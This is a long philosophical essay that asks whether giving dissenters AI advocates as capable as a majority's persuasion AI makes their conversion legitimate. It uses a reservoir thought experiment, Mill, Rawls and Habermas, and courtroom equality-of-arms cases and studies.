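# Equal access to AI advocates as a condition for legitimately persuading dissenters

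## What is the proposal, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Equal access to AI advocates is a proposed condition on using AI to persuade people who disagree with a majority. Under the proposal, the majority may let a powerful AI system argue with its opponents, provided that those opponents can use AI systems that argue for them just as capably. The idea belongs to an older debate in ethics and political philosophy about when someone who gives in to another person's arguments has really agreed.

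Suppose a society of 100 people has to decide whether to flood a nearby valley for a reservoir. Eighty are for it and 20 are against. The 80 have a powerful AI system that acts on their goals, and they use it to persuade the others. On the same evening, it starts a private conversation with each of the 20, which continues for as long as that person will talk. It can cite the hydrology and the costs. It learns that one of the 20 grew up in the valley and that another cares mostly about her water bill, and it adjusts what it tells them. It makes no threats and offers no bribes. By the end of the month, all 20 sincerely support the reservoir.

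The 80 could have simply outvoted them. An outvoted minority can accept a result as fair while still thinking it wrong, which is called losers' consent. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay (2026) tested a way to strengthen it. An AI interviewer collected people's experiences of various policy questions, and a visual display showed those experiences beside the predicted support for each policy. In a randomised experiment with 181 participants, using the display raised the perceived legitimacy of the decisions, although every participant had encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences. Nobody had to change sides. Conversion, by contrast, removes the dissent, so if the 80 persuaded them improperly, nobody is left who is inclined to object.

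Majorities and governments have always had reasons to want this, but until recently they found it expensive. *Polarization by Design* (2025), an economic model of how elites shape opinion, starts from the fact that a democratic policy needs enough citizens behind it. It argues that as AI makes persuasion cheaper, public preferences stop being a fixed constraint on elites and become closer to something that elites choose. The model predicts that elites will often choose an evenly split society over a unanimous one, so it does not forecast the reservoir case, but its premise about cost still applies there. The premise about ability has support too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI converts opponents of a policy more often than human experts do.

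### Why the agreement may not count

Agreement normally serves as both evidence and permission. If 20 sceptics look into a proposed reservoir and come to support it, that is some sign that the reservoir is a good idea. Someone who agreed to it also cannot easily complain afterwards that the others forced it on her. But both roles depend on how the agreement came about. Suppose an AI persuaded the 20, and could just as easily have hardened their opposition if it had been working for the other side. Then their support depends on who had the AI and hardly at all on the merits of the reservoir, so it is hard to see what that support is evidence of or why it should bind anyone.

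This worry also arises in medicine, where ethicists widely hold that a patient's consent is invalid if the doctor obtained it by manipulation (*The Ethics of Manipulation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026). They agree far less about which kinds of influence are manipulative.

Asking the 20 people who changed their minds will not settle whether they were persuaded legitimately. They now think the arguments for the reservoir were good, but people won over by flattery might well say the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes rational persuasion as honest, rational argument that leads people to "authentically endorse their new beliefs". Authenticity is the most important condition in that description, but nobody can judge it from the endorsement alone, so one has to examine how the people were persuaded.

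The process might be at fault because of lies, an appeal to fear, the privacy of the conversations, or the fact that nobody asked for them. One-sidedness is another plausible fault because it can do harm even when all of those are absent. Mitchell and Douglas (2024) argue that persuasion that works only by giving reasons can still wrong the person it persuades. In a separate article on targeted communication, Mitchell argues that a communicator who selects who sees which arguments is liable to mislead the audience, even when using only rational persuasion. In the reservoir case, the woman with the water bill hears that bills will fall, but nothing about the farms that would be flooded. The man from the valley hears about the generous compensation for the farms, but not what the dam will cost. Everything they hear is true, but it leaves out what an opponent of the reservoir would have made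 a point of telling them.

The inequality between the two groups is also a problem, whatever happens in any single conversation. In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna worries that persuasive AI may let a few powerful actors dominate the "marketplace of arguments", by which he means the stock of arguments people draw on when they discuss moral and political questions. Christiano argues in *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy* that a society threatens political equality when it systematically sorts its members into those who manipulate and those who are manipulated. If what the AI did was manipulation, the division between the 80 and the 20 looks uncomfortably like such a sorting.

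The 80 might reply that the 20 were already under one-sided influence, since most of their neighbours and newspapers favoured the reservoir. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of "nudges" (small changes in how a choice appears that steer people without forcing them) with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers cannot help bumping into each other, but that does not entitle one of them to bump a rival for a job out of the door on purpose. Similarly, public opinion is ordinarily lopsided, but that does not excuse a deliberate and well-equipped campaign to exploit the imbalance.

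Treating one-sidedness as the problem is also attractive because it suggests a remedy that doesn't require anyone to judge whether each argument is fair. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a study in which people evaluated AI answers on controversial issues, concludes that no standards for fair persuasion are both widely accepted and universally applicable. A rule about who gets an advocate appears not to need such standards. However, the study favors a single AI source that gives both sides' views and that both sides trust over several conflicting sources that are each trusted by one side. It acknowledges that there are also good arguments for AI built for advocacy.

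### The terms

Persuasion is a neutral term for changing what someone believes or wants by communicating with them. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, McKenna (2025) holds that persuasion aims to change attitudes, and treats when such a change is rational as a separate question.

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting weaknesses in a person's judgement instead of giving reasons. Philosophers have no agreed definition, and this one combines two ideas. The first, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses at length, is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning, usually because it is hidden. This fits subliminal messages but not nagging or guilt trips, which their victims notice. The second is exploitation. On Christiano's account, A wrongfully manipulates B when A moves B by a flawed process of reasoning, A knows that this works because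 B is unaware of the flaw or cannot correct it, and B would otherwise have gone in a direction that A does not want. Flaws include premises that A knows to be false and fear that interferes with thinking. Because of the condition about B's direction, if some of the 20 would have come to support the reservoir anyway, given plenty of time and a clear head, then on this account the AI did not wrongfully manipulate them, whatever methods it used.

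Researchers who test AI models have put more weight on openness. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. Rational persuasion has transparent goals and succeeds only if the evidence survives the target's scrutiny. An AI that hid who it was working for from the 20 would fall short of that standard, whatever it said about water.

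Persuasion is legitimate if it leaves people with no justified complaint about how it changed their minds, so that their later agreement counts as genuine agreement. A complaint can be justified even if the person never makes it. Persuasion can meet or fail this standard whether the resulting belief is true or false.

Defining legitimate persuasion as persuasion without manipulation seems to leave out some justified complaints. The woman who heard only about her bill has one. A person who received more true claims in an evening than anyone could weigh may have one too, which the definition of manipulation misses because every claim was a reason. Mitchell and Douglas add cases in which the persuader lacks the standing to persuade. For example, an acquaintance who presses excellent reasons, unasked, on a woman deciding whether to end a pregnancy may wrong her without saying anything misleading.

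A dissenter is someone who rejects the majority's view on a particular issue, so the 20 who oppose the reservoir may well be in the majority on the school budget. The AI that works for the 80 is a majority-serving AI, a system that acts on the majority's goals, including when it argues with dissenters.

An AI advocate is an AI system that argues for one party's position on that party's behalf. The closest idea in recent writing is the "agent advocate" that Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) propose in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*. They write about online markets, where they expect large companies to supply people with AI agents that act for the company. They instead want agents that the user controls and that act only in the user's interests. They distinguish a representative, who acts for one party as a lawyer should, from a go-between, who moves between the parties as a matchmaker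 does. An AI advocate is also a representative, but it argues for a dissenter's position, whereas an agent loyal to her interests might sometimes tell her that the majority is right.

### Two forms of the proposal

Parity is equality between the two sides' AI advocates in whatever respects one specifies. It resembles equality of arms, the legal principle that each party must be able to present its case without a substantial disadvantage against its opponent. With the terms in place, the proposal turns out to be two different claims, which are easy to run together:

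- **Parity is enough.** If each dissenter commands an AI advocate equal to the majority's, then the majority's persuasion of the dissenters is legitimate.
- **Parity is required but not enough.** If the dissenters lack such advocates, the persuasion is not legitimate. If they have them, it may still fail for some other reason.

One could claim that parity between advocates is enough to make persuasion legitimate, or that it is required but not enough. A single case in which the advocates are equal and a dissenter still has a justified complaint would refute the first claim. Two equally gifted liars, one on each side, might be such a case. Legitimate persuasion without parity would refute the second claim, and everyday life seems to be full of it. For example, when a doctor with accurate figures talks a patient out of a useless operation, nobody thinks that a rival doctor of equal skill should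 have been in the room.

A defender of the requirement could reply to the doctor example in two ways. First, the doctor and patient both want the patient to be healthy, while the 80 want a reservoir. The requirement could then apply only where the persuader's purposes may conflict with the target's, which is also where Christiano thinks wrongful manipulation occurs. Second, the patient has something like parity because she can get a second opinion.

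That second answer relies on the proposal's wording, which requires that dissenters have access to an equal advocate, not that they use it. Christiano's account of manipulation gives some support for requiring only access. He holds that victims of the kind of manipulation he thinks dangerous to political equality are not responsible for what happens to them, and he excludes people who had every resource to avoid it and were reckless or foolish. A dissenter who had an equal advocate available all month and never consulted it might be excluded too. Whether she is surely depends on how easy it was to consult and whether she had any reason to suspect that she needed to.

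### Whom the advocate talks to

The dissenters' advocate could address either of two audiences, and many disagreements about parity are really about which audience people have in mind.

An answering advocate speaks to the dissenter, in reply to the majority's AI. The majority's AI would tell the woman with the water bill that bills will fall, and her own advocate would then tell her about the farms and the price of the dam. A campaigning advocate tries to win over members of the majority. It would make the case for the valley to the 80.

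If the 20 dissenters have only answering advocates, and none of the 80 changes their mind unprompted, the number in favour of the reservoir can end anywhere between 80 and 100. With campaigning advocates it can end anywhere between 0 and 100, because the 80 can be persuaded too. An answering advocate is therefore enough for a dissenter who complains that she heard only one side. But however capable it is, it doesn't help if her complaint is that only the 20 could have had their minds changed. A campaigning advocate would help, but only if the 80 are willing to listen, and they have less reason to than the 20 did.

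Small versions of the campaigning advocate already exist. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), an experiment on group chats, gave some participants ("Seniors") the authority to allocate extra pay and told the others ("Juniors") that their pay depended on the Seniors' evaluations, so disagreeing carried a real risk. In one condition, an AI raised dissenting points unprompted. In another, the low-power minority member could also message the AI, which paraphrased the message and posted it as its own, and the majority could not tell which of its points came from a person. The experimenters wanted to know whether this made the minority member feel safer and more satisfied, which is a separate question from whether it persuaded anyone. The second design also shows how protecting a dissenter can conflict with the openness expected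 of rational persuasion, because it hides whom the AI is speaking for.

There are broadly three replies to the proposal. One is that parity is enough. Once each of the 20 has an equal advocate to turn to, what they come to believe is up to them, and their agreement counts. Another is that parity is one of several conditions, such as honesty or the freedom to refuse the conversation. The last is that parity doesn't matter, either because the only question is whether the 20 changed their minds for good reasons, or because the 80 had no right to use an AI to persuade them at all.

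## Why would an equal advocate make persuasion legitimate?

Four older arguments about speech and democracy can each support equal access to AI advocates. They appeal to truth, to fairness between citizens, to the conditions of free discussion, and to what a losing side has reason to accept. None was made with AI in mind, so each needs an extra step from its original conclusion to one about AI advocates, and that step is often the doubtful one.

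### Truth

John Stuart Mill (1859), in *On Liberty*, argues that a person can hold a true opinion and still not know that it is true, if she has never come to grips with what others say against it. He exempts geometry, where all the argument is on one side. In morals, politics and ordinary life, he thinks that three-quarters of the case for any disputed opinion consists in clearing away the case for its rivals. Applied to persuasion, his reasoning goes like this:

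1. On a disputed question, the truth depends on how two sets of conflicting reasons balance.
2. Someone who knows only one set has no ground for preferring the opinion it supports.
3. She knows the other set properly only if she has heard it at its strongest, from people who believe it and do their utmost for it.
4. So if only one side has argued with her, she has no ground for her new opinion until someone argues the other side just as well.

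A dissenter can need an advocate's help even though she held the opposing view until recently, because she probably held it in the form she had picked up from her neighbours. When the majority's AI tells the man from the valley that the dam will also protect the towns downstream from floods, there may be a good answer that he has never heard.

Equality here means that the two sides put their cases with equal force. Mill says that unless people defend both sides of the great political antagonisms, such as liberty and discipline, "with equal talent and energy", one side will outweigh the other. He even leans towards the weaker side, saying that if either opinion deserves special encouragement, it is the one in the minority, because it represents neglected interests. He would presumably have accepted an advocate for the dissenters who was slightly better than the majority's.

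An answering advocate is enough to repair the dissenter's own belief, but Mill worries most about people who repeat the accepted opinion without understanding it. The 80 may never have heard a good argument for leaving the valley alone, and only a campaigning advocate would bring them one. If the majority's AI persuades all 100 people to support the reservoir, nobody will be left to argue against it, and Mill thinks beliefs lose their meaning without opponents. He accepts that agreement will spread as humanity improves, but he wants teachers to find a way to press the difficulties on a learner as "a dissentient champion, eager for his conversion" would. An AI advocate would do this if it went on making the case for the valley after its last human defender had changed sides.

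Mill's argument supports parity as a requirement, at least on questions where there is something to be said on both sides. It partly accounts for the doctor who talks a patient out of a useless operation, because some medical questions are close to geometry, where there is nothing to be said for the wrong answer. But Mill thinks that even in natural science a rival explanation is always possible. His argument does not show that parity is enough. He admits that free discussion often makes sectarian feeling worse, because people reject a truth more violently when an opponent proclaims it. He expects the benefit to go to "the calmer and more disinterested bystander", which does not describe a man whose childhood home is about to be flooded.

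Mill also wants people to hear arguments from "persons who actually believe them", not second-hand from their own teachers. An AI advocate may not meet this condition, because an AI that argues for the valley would argue for the dam just as readily if someone told it to. Mill partly answers this himself. He says that where an important truth has no opponents, we must imagine some and give them the strongest arguments "which the most skilful devil's advocate can conjure up". So he seems to value belief largely because believers try hard and know which considerations matter to their own side. An AI can argue tirelessly, and the 20 can tell it what matters to them.

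But a believer's conviction is also evidence. If an engineer who has built dams for 30 years risks her job to oppose this one, that alone should make people wonder. An AI arguing for an assigned side provides no comparable evidence. That is also true of the majority's AI, so the contest stays equal, but listeners lose a kind of evidence that human argument used to provide. Mill's distrust of second-hand arguments also counts against the single balanced source that *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* preferred, at least if the majority runs it.

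The American doctrine of counter-speech holds that the cure for bad speech is more speech, provided there is time for it. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Anita Whitney, who had attended a meeting to organise a branch of the Communist Party in California. Justice Louis Brandeis agreed with the result, but in a separate opinion, which the National Constitution Center's *Whitney v. California* reprints in part, he argued that discussion ordinarily protects people well enough against harmful doctrines. If there is time to expose falsehoods by discussing them, the remedy is "more speech, not enforced silence". On this view, a government should then let the speech go ahead and rely on the reply, because open discussion can defeat a bad argument.

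Brandeis asks only that a reply come before the harm does, not that it be equal. Private AI persuasion makes a timely reply hard because critics cannot answer a conversation they never saw, and by the time the 20 discuss their conversations with each other, they may all have changed their minds. An answering advocate would solve this particular problem rather well, because the dissenter could show it what the majority's AI had just told her and get a reply within seconds.

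Brandeis's argument for counter-speech leaves open whether it is enough to give people an equal advocate and then leave them alone. He was asking when a government may punish speech, which is a separate question from whether the agreement that speech produces should count. A society might rightly refuse to ban the majority's AI and still decline to treat 20 conversions as consent. Brandeis also expected citizens to make an effort. The National Constitution Center's excerpt includes his warning that "the greatest menace to freedom is an inert people", and an advocate would do little for people who never consulted it.

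### Fairness

Even if nobody could tell whether the reservoir was a good idea, the 20 could complain that the 80 had a powerful means of changing their minds, while they had nothing similar to use on the 80. The American philosopher John Rawls offers a basis for this complaint. He distinguishes a liberty from its worth, meaning how much use a person can make of it. A rich citizen and a poor one may have the same right to publish, but the rich one gets more out of it. Rawls tolerates such differences for most liberties, but he guarantees the "fair value" of political liberties.

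Peter, in *The Political Egalitarian's Dilemma*, quotes Rawls's standard that citizens who are "similarly gifted and motivated" should have roughly an equal chance of influencing policy, whatever their economic and social class. Rawls worries mainly that people with greater means can combine and crowd out the rest, because politics has limited room. *What is the Argument for the Fair Value of Political Liberty?* (2020) points out that he never states his full reasoning clearly, and reconstructs it from two strands in his work. Christiano, quoted in *Democratic Equality beyond Deliberation*, argues that even when groups have equal voting power, collective decisions are less likely to advance the interests of those with less voice in public debate.

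The political scientists Jack Knight and James Johnson (1997) go further than Rawls. They ask for equal opportunity of political influence, which according to Peter has two parts. Inequalities must not give anyone an unfair advantage, so participation has to be voluntary and free of coercion. They must also not leave anyone at an unfair disadvantage, so every citizen needs the personal resources to take part effectively. Knight and Johnson count among these resources basic cognitive skills, the effective use of cultural resources, and the capacity to form "authentic preferences". The argument for parity is then:

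1. Citizens should have roughly equal opportunities to influence political decisions.
2. A highly capable AI advocate is a means of influencing them.
3. If the majority has such an advocate and the dissenters do not, their opportunities are unequal.
4. So the majority's persuasion is unfair unless the dissenters have one too.

This argument calls for a campaigning advocate, since an answering one gives the dissenter no influence over anyone else.

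It is less clear that fairness between citizens requires equality between sides. Suppose 80 people support the reservoir, 20 oppose it, and they have 100 hours of AI advocacy to share. If each person gets one hour, the case for the reservoir gets 80 hours and the case against gets 20. If each side gets 50 hours, each dissenter gets two and a half hours, four times as much as each supporter. Someone who cares about equal citizens should prefer the first division, but parity sounds more like the second. Mill avoids this difficulty because he is concerned with opinions rather than people.

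A defender of the fairness argument could reply that citizens need advocates of equal quality. If everyone can use the same AI model, the two advocates are evenly matched in any single conversation, even though the 80 can have more conversations. On this reading, the argument justifies only equal quality, which is a narrower kind of parity than its supporters may have wanted.

The fairness argument also applies to fewer cases. Rawls guarantees fair value only to the political liberties. He thought that extending the guarantee to religion, for example by giving extra help to people whose faith demands long pilgrimages, would divide society. The argument therefore covers a campaign for a reservoir, but it would need some addition to cover a case many people would find worse, in which a majority sends an AI to convert a religious minority.

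Peter raises a problem for any version of political equality, including equal access to AI advocates. A weak version gives everyone the same general-purpose means, while a strong version gives everyone the same effective ability to use them. Under the weak version, all 20 dissenters get a login to the same model, but the woman who has never learned how to question an AI gets little from it. Society may then be too quick to treat her agreement as legitimate.

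Under the strong version, someone has to correct for such differences, which means deciding in advance what counts as effective participation. Peter gives the example of education. If society treats a certain educational programme as a precondition of equal debate, a minority that thinks the programme is culturally biased will find it harder to say so, because the programme is no longer up for debate. With AI advocates, the majority might decide that some dissenters need an unusually insistent advocate, or that a certain dissenter's attachment to the valley is not an authentic preference. It would then be settling contested questions about the dissenters before they had a chance to argue. Abdullah, in *Introduction to the Special Issue*, describes a similar tension between equality and equity in formal politics and in public life more widely.

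One reply is to let people debate the conditions of debate too, and to treat every such condition as provisional. Peter calls this the only plausible view of how far deliberation should extend, but still concludes that deliberative procedures are not sufficient for legitimacy. For parity, this means the 20 should have a say in what kind of advocate they get. It also means the fairness argument supports requiring parity but gives little support to the claim that parity is enough.

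In a later book, Knight and Johnson defended political equality on different grounds. According to Crooked Timber's *Democratic legitimacy and democracy's priority* (2013), they justify freedom and equality by how much more effective these make the democratic process. On that view, defending parity requires knowing how contests between equal advocates turn out, which economists have studied with formal models.

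### Free discussion

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a practical discourse, meaning a discussion about what to do in which only the better argument has force. He takes his rules for such a discussion from the legal theorist Robert Alexy. Anyone who can speak and act may take part, question or introduce any assertion, and express their attitudes, desires and needs. No coercion, inside or outside the discussion, may prevent people from using these rights.

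Neither author proposed an equal advocate, but one can build a case for it from their rules:

1. Agreement counts only if it comes from a discussion in which everyone can question and object.
2. A person facing a far more capable AI has the right to question and object but often cannot use it, because she does not know which question would expose the weak point.
3. An equally capable advocate could find that question for her.
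4. So her agreement counts only if she has such an advocate, or something that does the same job.

People need an equal ability to question and object, but they need not be equally successful. *Democratic Equality beyond Deliberation* describes the deliberative ideal as one where each speaker's influence matches the strength of their reasons. If the case for the reservoir is better, it should win more people over. Equal advocates are supposed to cancel out differences in skill, so that only the difference in reasons is left.

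An answering advocate can do the questioning. But the reservoir affects all 100 people, and the rules allow anyone to introduce an assertion into the common discussion, so the 80 would have to listen as well. They would also have to be open to changing their minds, and the majority's AI does little to make that possible. Suppose the woman with the water bill shows it that its savings figure is wrong. It will drop that argument and try another, but it won't tell the 80 that the reservoir might be a mistake unless they have asked it to. Habermas calls this strategic action and contrasts it with a sincere attempt to reach an understanding. If she had an equally strategic advocate, she would be listening to two AIs that could both persuade her but that nobody could persuade.

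Alexy treats legal argument as a special case of practical discourse even though lawyers argue to win, because they must still present their claims as correct and give reasons for them. This suggests that the dissenter could be in the position of a judge who hears two advocates argue to win and decides on the reasons they give. The comparison fairly describes what an answering advocate would do, but the dissenter, unlike a judge, has a stake in the case.

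Some deliberative theorists claim that the right procedure is sufficient for legitimacy. Peter attributes this view to the philosopher Joshua Cohen, who requires that people justify their views to everyone, appeal to the common good, and have equal opportunities for effective influence. Equal advocates would help meet the last condition but do little for the others. So even if Cohen is right, equal advocates would be only part of a sufficient procedure.

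Lynn Sanders and Iris Marion Young object to the deliberative ideal. They argue that it favours people who speak in a calm, general and well-organised way, who tend to have status already. Sanders would make room for testimony, in which people tell their own stories without having to argue for a common position, and Young for greeting, rhetoric and storytelling. An AI advocate would answer part of this objection, since it can turn a halting complaint into a fluent case. But the man from the valley may not want his grief turned into an argument about the value of rural heritage. If the 80 will only listen to him in that form, the advocate has helped him conform to the bias that Sanders and Young criticise.

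Some critics think deliberative theory overvalues agreement, and political theorists influenced by John Dewey have a related complaint. These theorists think people form political opinions as members of groups with lasting interests, and that a healthy democracy depends on those groups continuing to compete and bargain. If twenty opponents of a dam stick together, they might get a smaller dam or better compensation for the farms. An AI that persuades them one at a time, in private, breaks up the group that could have bargained, and giving each of them a personal advocate does not restore it. Perhaps the advocate should work for the whole group. It could then tell each member what the others were hearing and ask whether they wanted to negotiate before anyone changed sides.

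### Acceptance

People who lose a vote or an argument can often blame the way their side presented its case. If their side presented its case as well as possible, they have one less reason to reject the result.

*What Deliberative Democracy Means* supplies the premise that citizens who impose their will on others owe those others reasons they can follow. A second premise, which Peter attributes to the philosopher James Bohman, is that no one should be counted as consenting to a decision if she had no opportunity to voice dissent. Bohman is concerned about groups that society shuts out of the debate and then counts as having agreed, and the 20 have reason to fear the same treatment. But if an advocate put their case superbly to the people who had to hear it and it still failed, the remaining disagreement is about merits or values. People who share a society have to accept losing some disagreements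 of that kind, so the 20 have reason to accept the outcome.

Strictly speaking, this argument requires a good advocate, not an equal one. If both sides had equally clumsy advocates, the losers could still say their case was put badly. They might not have that excuse if their advocate was excellent, even if the other side's was very slightly better. But when one side already has the most capable AI available, the other can reasonably ask for the same, because that AI shows how well a case can be put.

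The kind of advocate the argument requires depends on how the 20 lose. If the 80 outvote them, the 80 made the decision, so a campaigning advocate should have put the case for the valley to the 80. If the 20 change their own minds, each of them made the decision that matters, so an answering advocate is enough.

Fulay reviews earlier work suggesting that people's acceptance of a decision depends less on the outcome than on whether they think the procedure was fair. In the experiment with the AI interviewer, participants who used the display of other people's experiences also came to see others as more rational and more worthy of respect. The display did not consistently make them more curious about others or more willing to engage with them, and seeing different views sometimes drew their attention to divisions. None of the participants had an advocate, however, so the experiment provides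 little evidence about whether a strong one would have helped. Experiments on fairness in trials are more relevant to that question.

Dissenters can also feel that a process was fair when it was not. A majority could give them an impressive advocate in order to stop their complaints. A defender can correctly reply that the argument concerns what people have reason to accept, whatever they feel. But we cannot know whether the dissenters have reason to accept the result without knowing whether the procedure was fair, and the argument from acceptance cannot establish that on its own.

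Even so, this argument comes closer than the others to showing that parity is enough, because it works by removing complaints, and persuasion is legitimate when no justified complaint remains. But it removes only the complaint that one side's case was badly put. If both advocates lie equally well, the dissenter can still justifiably complain of being deceived.

The argument also applies better to dissenters who were outvoted than to those who changed their minds. An outvoted dissenter who accepts the result can still check whether the bills fall, and campaign against the next dam if they don't. Once all 20 have changed their minds, only their advocate might still do this, if it keeps checking after they stop asking it to.

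## What do courts show about giving both sides an equal advocate?

Courts have long used a version of the proposed arrangement. In an adversarial trial, a lawyer argues for each of two opposing sides, and a judge or jury decides. Trials therefore offer evidence about how equal two advocates need to be and what happens when they are unequal. But trials also have many rules that have little to do with equality, and most of those rules are missing when an AI talks to a dissenter at home.

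### Why courts use partisan advocates

In a 1958 report on the professional duties of lawyers, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller and the lawyer John Randall argued against having judges investigate cases themselves, as judges do in inquisitorial systems. They thought that a person investigating alone soon settles on a familiar explanation and then mostly notices what fits it. Two advocates, each making the best case they can for a different reading of the facts, can keep the judge from making up her mind too early. The man who grew up in the valley might need the same help. Once he has heard that the compensation is generous, he may stop asking questions unless someone gives him a reason to go on.

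In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), Fuller defines adjudication as a process that guarantees each party an opportunity to present proofs and reasoned arguments. He derives its other requirements from this guarantee. Someone must hear the arguments, she must be impartial, and her decision must be rationally defensible, or the arguments would be pointless. A judge at a livestock fair is also impartial, but she doesn't have to let the farmers argue about their cows, so she is not adjudicating in Fuller's sense.

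The legal scholar Monroe Freedman puts more weight on rights. In *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System*, he says that legal representation affects a person's ability to assert any other right, and he quotes a colleague who ranks the adversary system with freedom of speech and assembly as a pillar of the American constitution. On this view, a dissenter could be owed an advocate even if advocates didn't help anyone find the truth. Freedman acknowledges that the system has fierce critics, many of them lawyers and judges.

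He had also claimed, in an earlier work, that all the relevant facts are most likely to come out when each side has a skilled partisan. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested this on 104 first-year law students, who played lawyers in a case about whether a man had stabbed a friend in self-defence. The students bought facts from the experimenter, at a price that rose with each purchase, and then chose which ones to pass on to the judge. The experimenters told half the students to win for a client, and these students believed that their pay depended partly on the verdict. They told the other half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The experimenters also controlled what share of the facts favoured each side.

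Partisan students did not generally investigate harder. They did so only when the evidence was going against them. If just a quarter of the facts favoured their client, they bought 26 on average, while neutral students in the same position bought about 20. Nor did two partisans present more distinct facts than two neutral lawyers. What changed was the balance of the evidence that reached the judge:

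| Who presented the evidence | When the lawyers found 50–50 | When the lawyers found 25–75 |
|---|---|---|
| Two neutral lawyers | 50–50 | 25–75 |
| One partisan and one neutral lawyer | 60–40 in favour of the partisan's client | 33–67, where the partisan had the weaker case |
| Two partisan lawyers | 50–50 | 36–64 |

The middle row is relevant to the rival idea of a single balanced AI source. Two neutral lawyers passed on the evidence undistorted, which supports that idea. But a neutral lawyer facing a partisan one did not cancel the partisan's bias. A balanced source might therefore work well on its own but only weakly counter the majority's AI.

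Two partisan advocates' biases cancelled out when the evidence was even, but otherwise they made the weaker side look stronger than it was. If the facts favoured the reservoir three to one, two such advocates would make the margin look like less than two to one. Lind and colleagues see some value in this, because the facts that lawyers happen to find may be unrepresentative, and the bias protects the party who was unlucky. But when the facts are representative, the same bias keeps the judge from seeing how strong the better case is.

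This was a small experiment with students, some of whom had no real opponent, and it measured the evidence presented, not the verdicts. The result might also be different with AI advocates. The bias arose because searching was costly and only the side with the weaker evidence thought more of it was worth the expense. If searching were almost free, both advocates might continue until they had found everything, and a patient dissenter would then hear the true balance of the evidence.

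### How equal the law requires the two sides to be

The US Supreme Court first established a right to a lawyer for defendants facing the death penalty, in Powell v. Alabama (1932). In Gideon v. Wainwright (1963), it required states to provide a lawyer for people accused of serious crimes who could not afford one. In Ake v. Oklahoma (1985), it required states to give a defendant access to a competent psychiatrist if his sanity is likely to be a significant issue at trial. But the defendant has no right to choose the psychiatrist, and the state need not pay for everything a richer defendant could afford. These rights aim to ensure an adequate defence, which may still be much weaker than the prosecution.

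European human rights law explicitly compares the two sides' positions under a principle called equality of arms. In Dombo Beheer v. Netherlands (1993), a company and a bank disagreed about what they had agreed at a meeting attended by only one person from each side. The Dutch courts let the bank's representative testify but not the company's, and the European Court of Human Rights found this unfair. Both sides had lawyers, so the inequality lay in the evidence. The 20 could face a similar inequality if the majority's AI had the full hydrological survey and their own advocate had only the press release.

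The same court considered a much larger imbalance in *Steel and Morris v. United Kingdom* (2005). McDonald's had sued two campaigners for libel over a leaflet that criticised the company. Helen Steel was a part-time bar worker who earned at most £65 a week, and David Morris was an unwaged single parent. English law provided no legal aid for libel cases and required the two to prove that the leaflet's claims were true. The trial took 313 court days, with 130 witnesses and about 40,000 pages of documents. McDonald's had a team of specialist lawyers and spent an estimated £10 million or more. Steel and Morris had occasional help from volunteers but argued alone for most of the trial. They lost, and after an appeal Steel owed £36,000 and Morris £40,000.

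The British government replied that the defendants had coped, since they had proved several of the leaflet's claims and the judges had helped by rephrasing their questions to witnesses and relaxing the formalities. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the judges had done their best, but held that neither this help nor the volunteer lawyers could replace "competent and sustained representation by an experienced lawyer familiar with the case". It ruled that the trial was unfair because the denial of legal aid had contributed to an unacceptable inequality of arms.

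Even so, the court said that a state need not use public money to secure "total equality of arms", as long as each side has a reasonable opportunity to present its case without a substantial disadvantage. Whether this requires a publicly funded lawyer depends on what is at stake, how complex the case is, and how well the person can represent herself. In an earlier case, the court found that a well-educated journalist did not need such a lawyer to prove one main allegation in a trial of about two weeks.

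If courts are the model, the proposal's requirement of an advocate "as capable as the majority's" is too strict, because a dissenter whose AI was slightly worse would have no grounds for complaint. But the legal standard also rules out a fixed minimum. An advocate that gave the woman with the water bill a reasonable chance this year might leave her at a substantial disadvantage next year if the majority bought a much better one. The standard also depends on complexity, so she might need no advocate at all if the majority's AI were limited to a few simple public claims. The court mentions simpler procedure as an alternative to legal aid.

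Equal access to AI advocates would cost less than equal access to lawyers, which is a reason to ask for more equality from AI. The British government had argued that states do not have unlimited money for legal aid, and cost is an obvious reason to stop short of total equality. An experienced libel lawyer who works for Steel cannot work for anyone else that day. But a second copy of an AI model is far cheaper than a second lawyer, so a majority that refused to share the model it already used would need a reason other than cost.

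### How much the advocate matters

A good lawyer's effect on a case is hard to measure because clients and lawyers choose each other. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, avoided this problem by using a natural experiment in Philadelphia. From April 1993, a clerk assigned every fifth murder defendant who could not afford a lawyer to the public defender's office. The others got private lawyers whom judges appointed and the county paid. The study covers 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005.

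Anderson and Heaton compared defendants by the lawyer they were first assigned, because that assignment was close to random. Many defendants later changed lawyers, so comparing them by who ended up representing them would have been misleading. Of those first assigned to the public defender, 19.5% received a life sentence, against 26.2% of the rest, a difference of 6.7 percentage points. But the assignment determined who represented the defendant in only about 44% of cases. Dividing 6.7 by 0.44 gives a reduction of about 15 points for defendants whose lawyer did depend on the assignment. After adjusting for defendants' backgrounds and charges, Anderson and Heaton estimated that having a public defender lowered the chance of a life sentence by 16 points, a 62% reduction. It also cut expected time in prison by 24%, or about two and a half years.

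The result for murder convictions is less secure. The adjusted estimate is a 19% reduction, but the unadjusted one is less than half as large and could be due to chance. Public defenders made no clear difference to whether a client was found guilty of anything. The effect may be unusually large in Philadelphia, since Anderson and Heaton cite a study of federal courts in which public defenders reduced sentences by 16%. Anderson had worked for the Philadelphia defenders' association, but cases were assigned almost at random, so it is hard to see how his past job could have produced the result.

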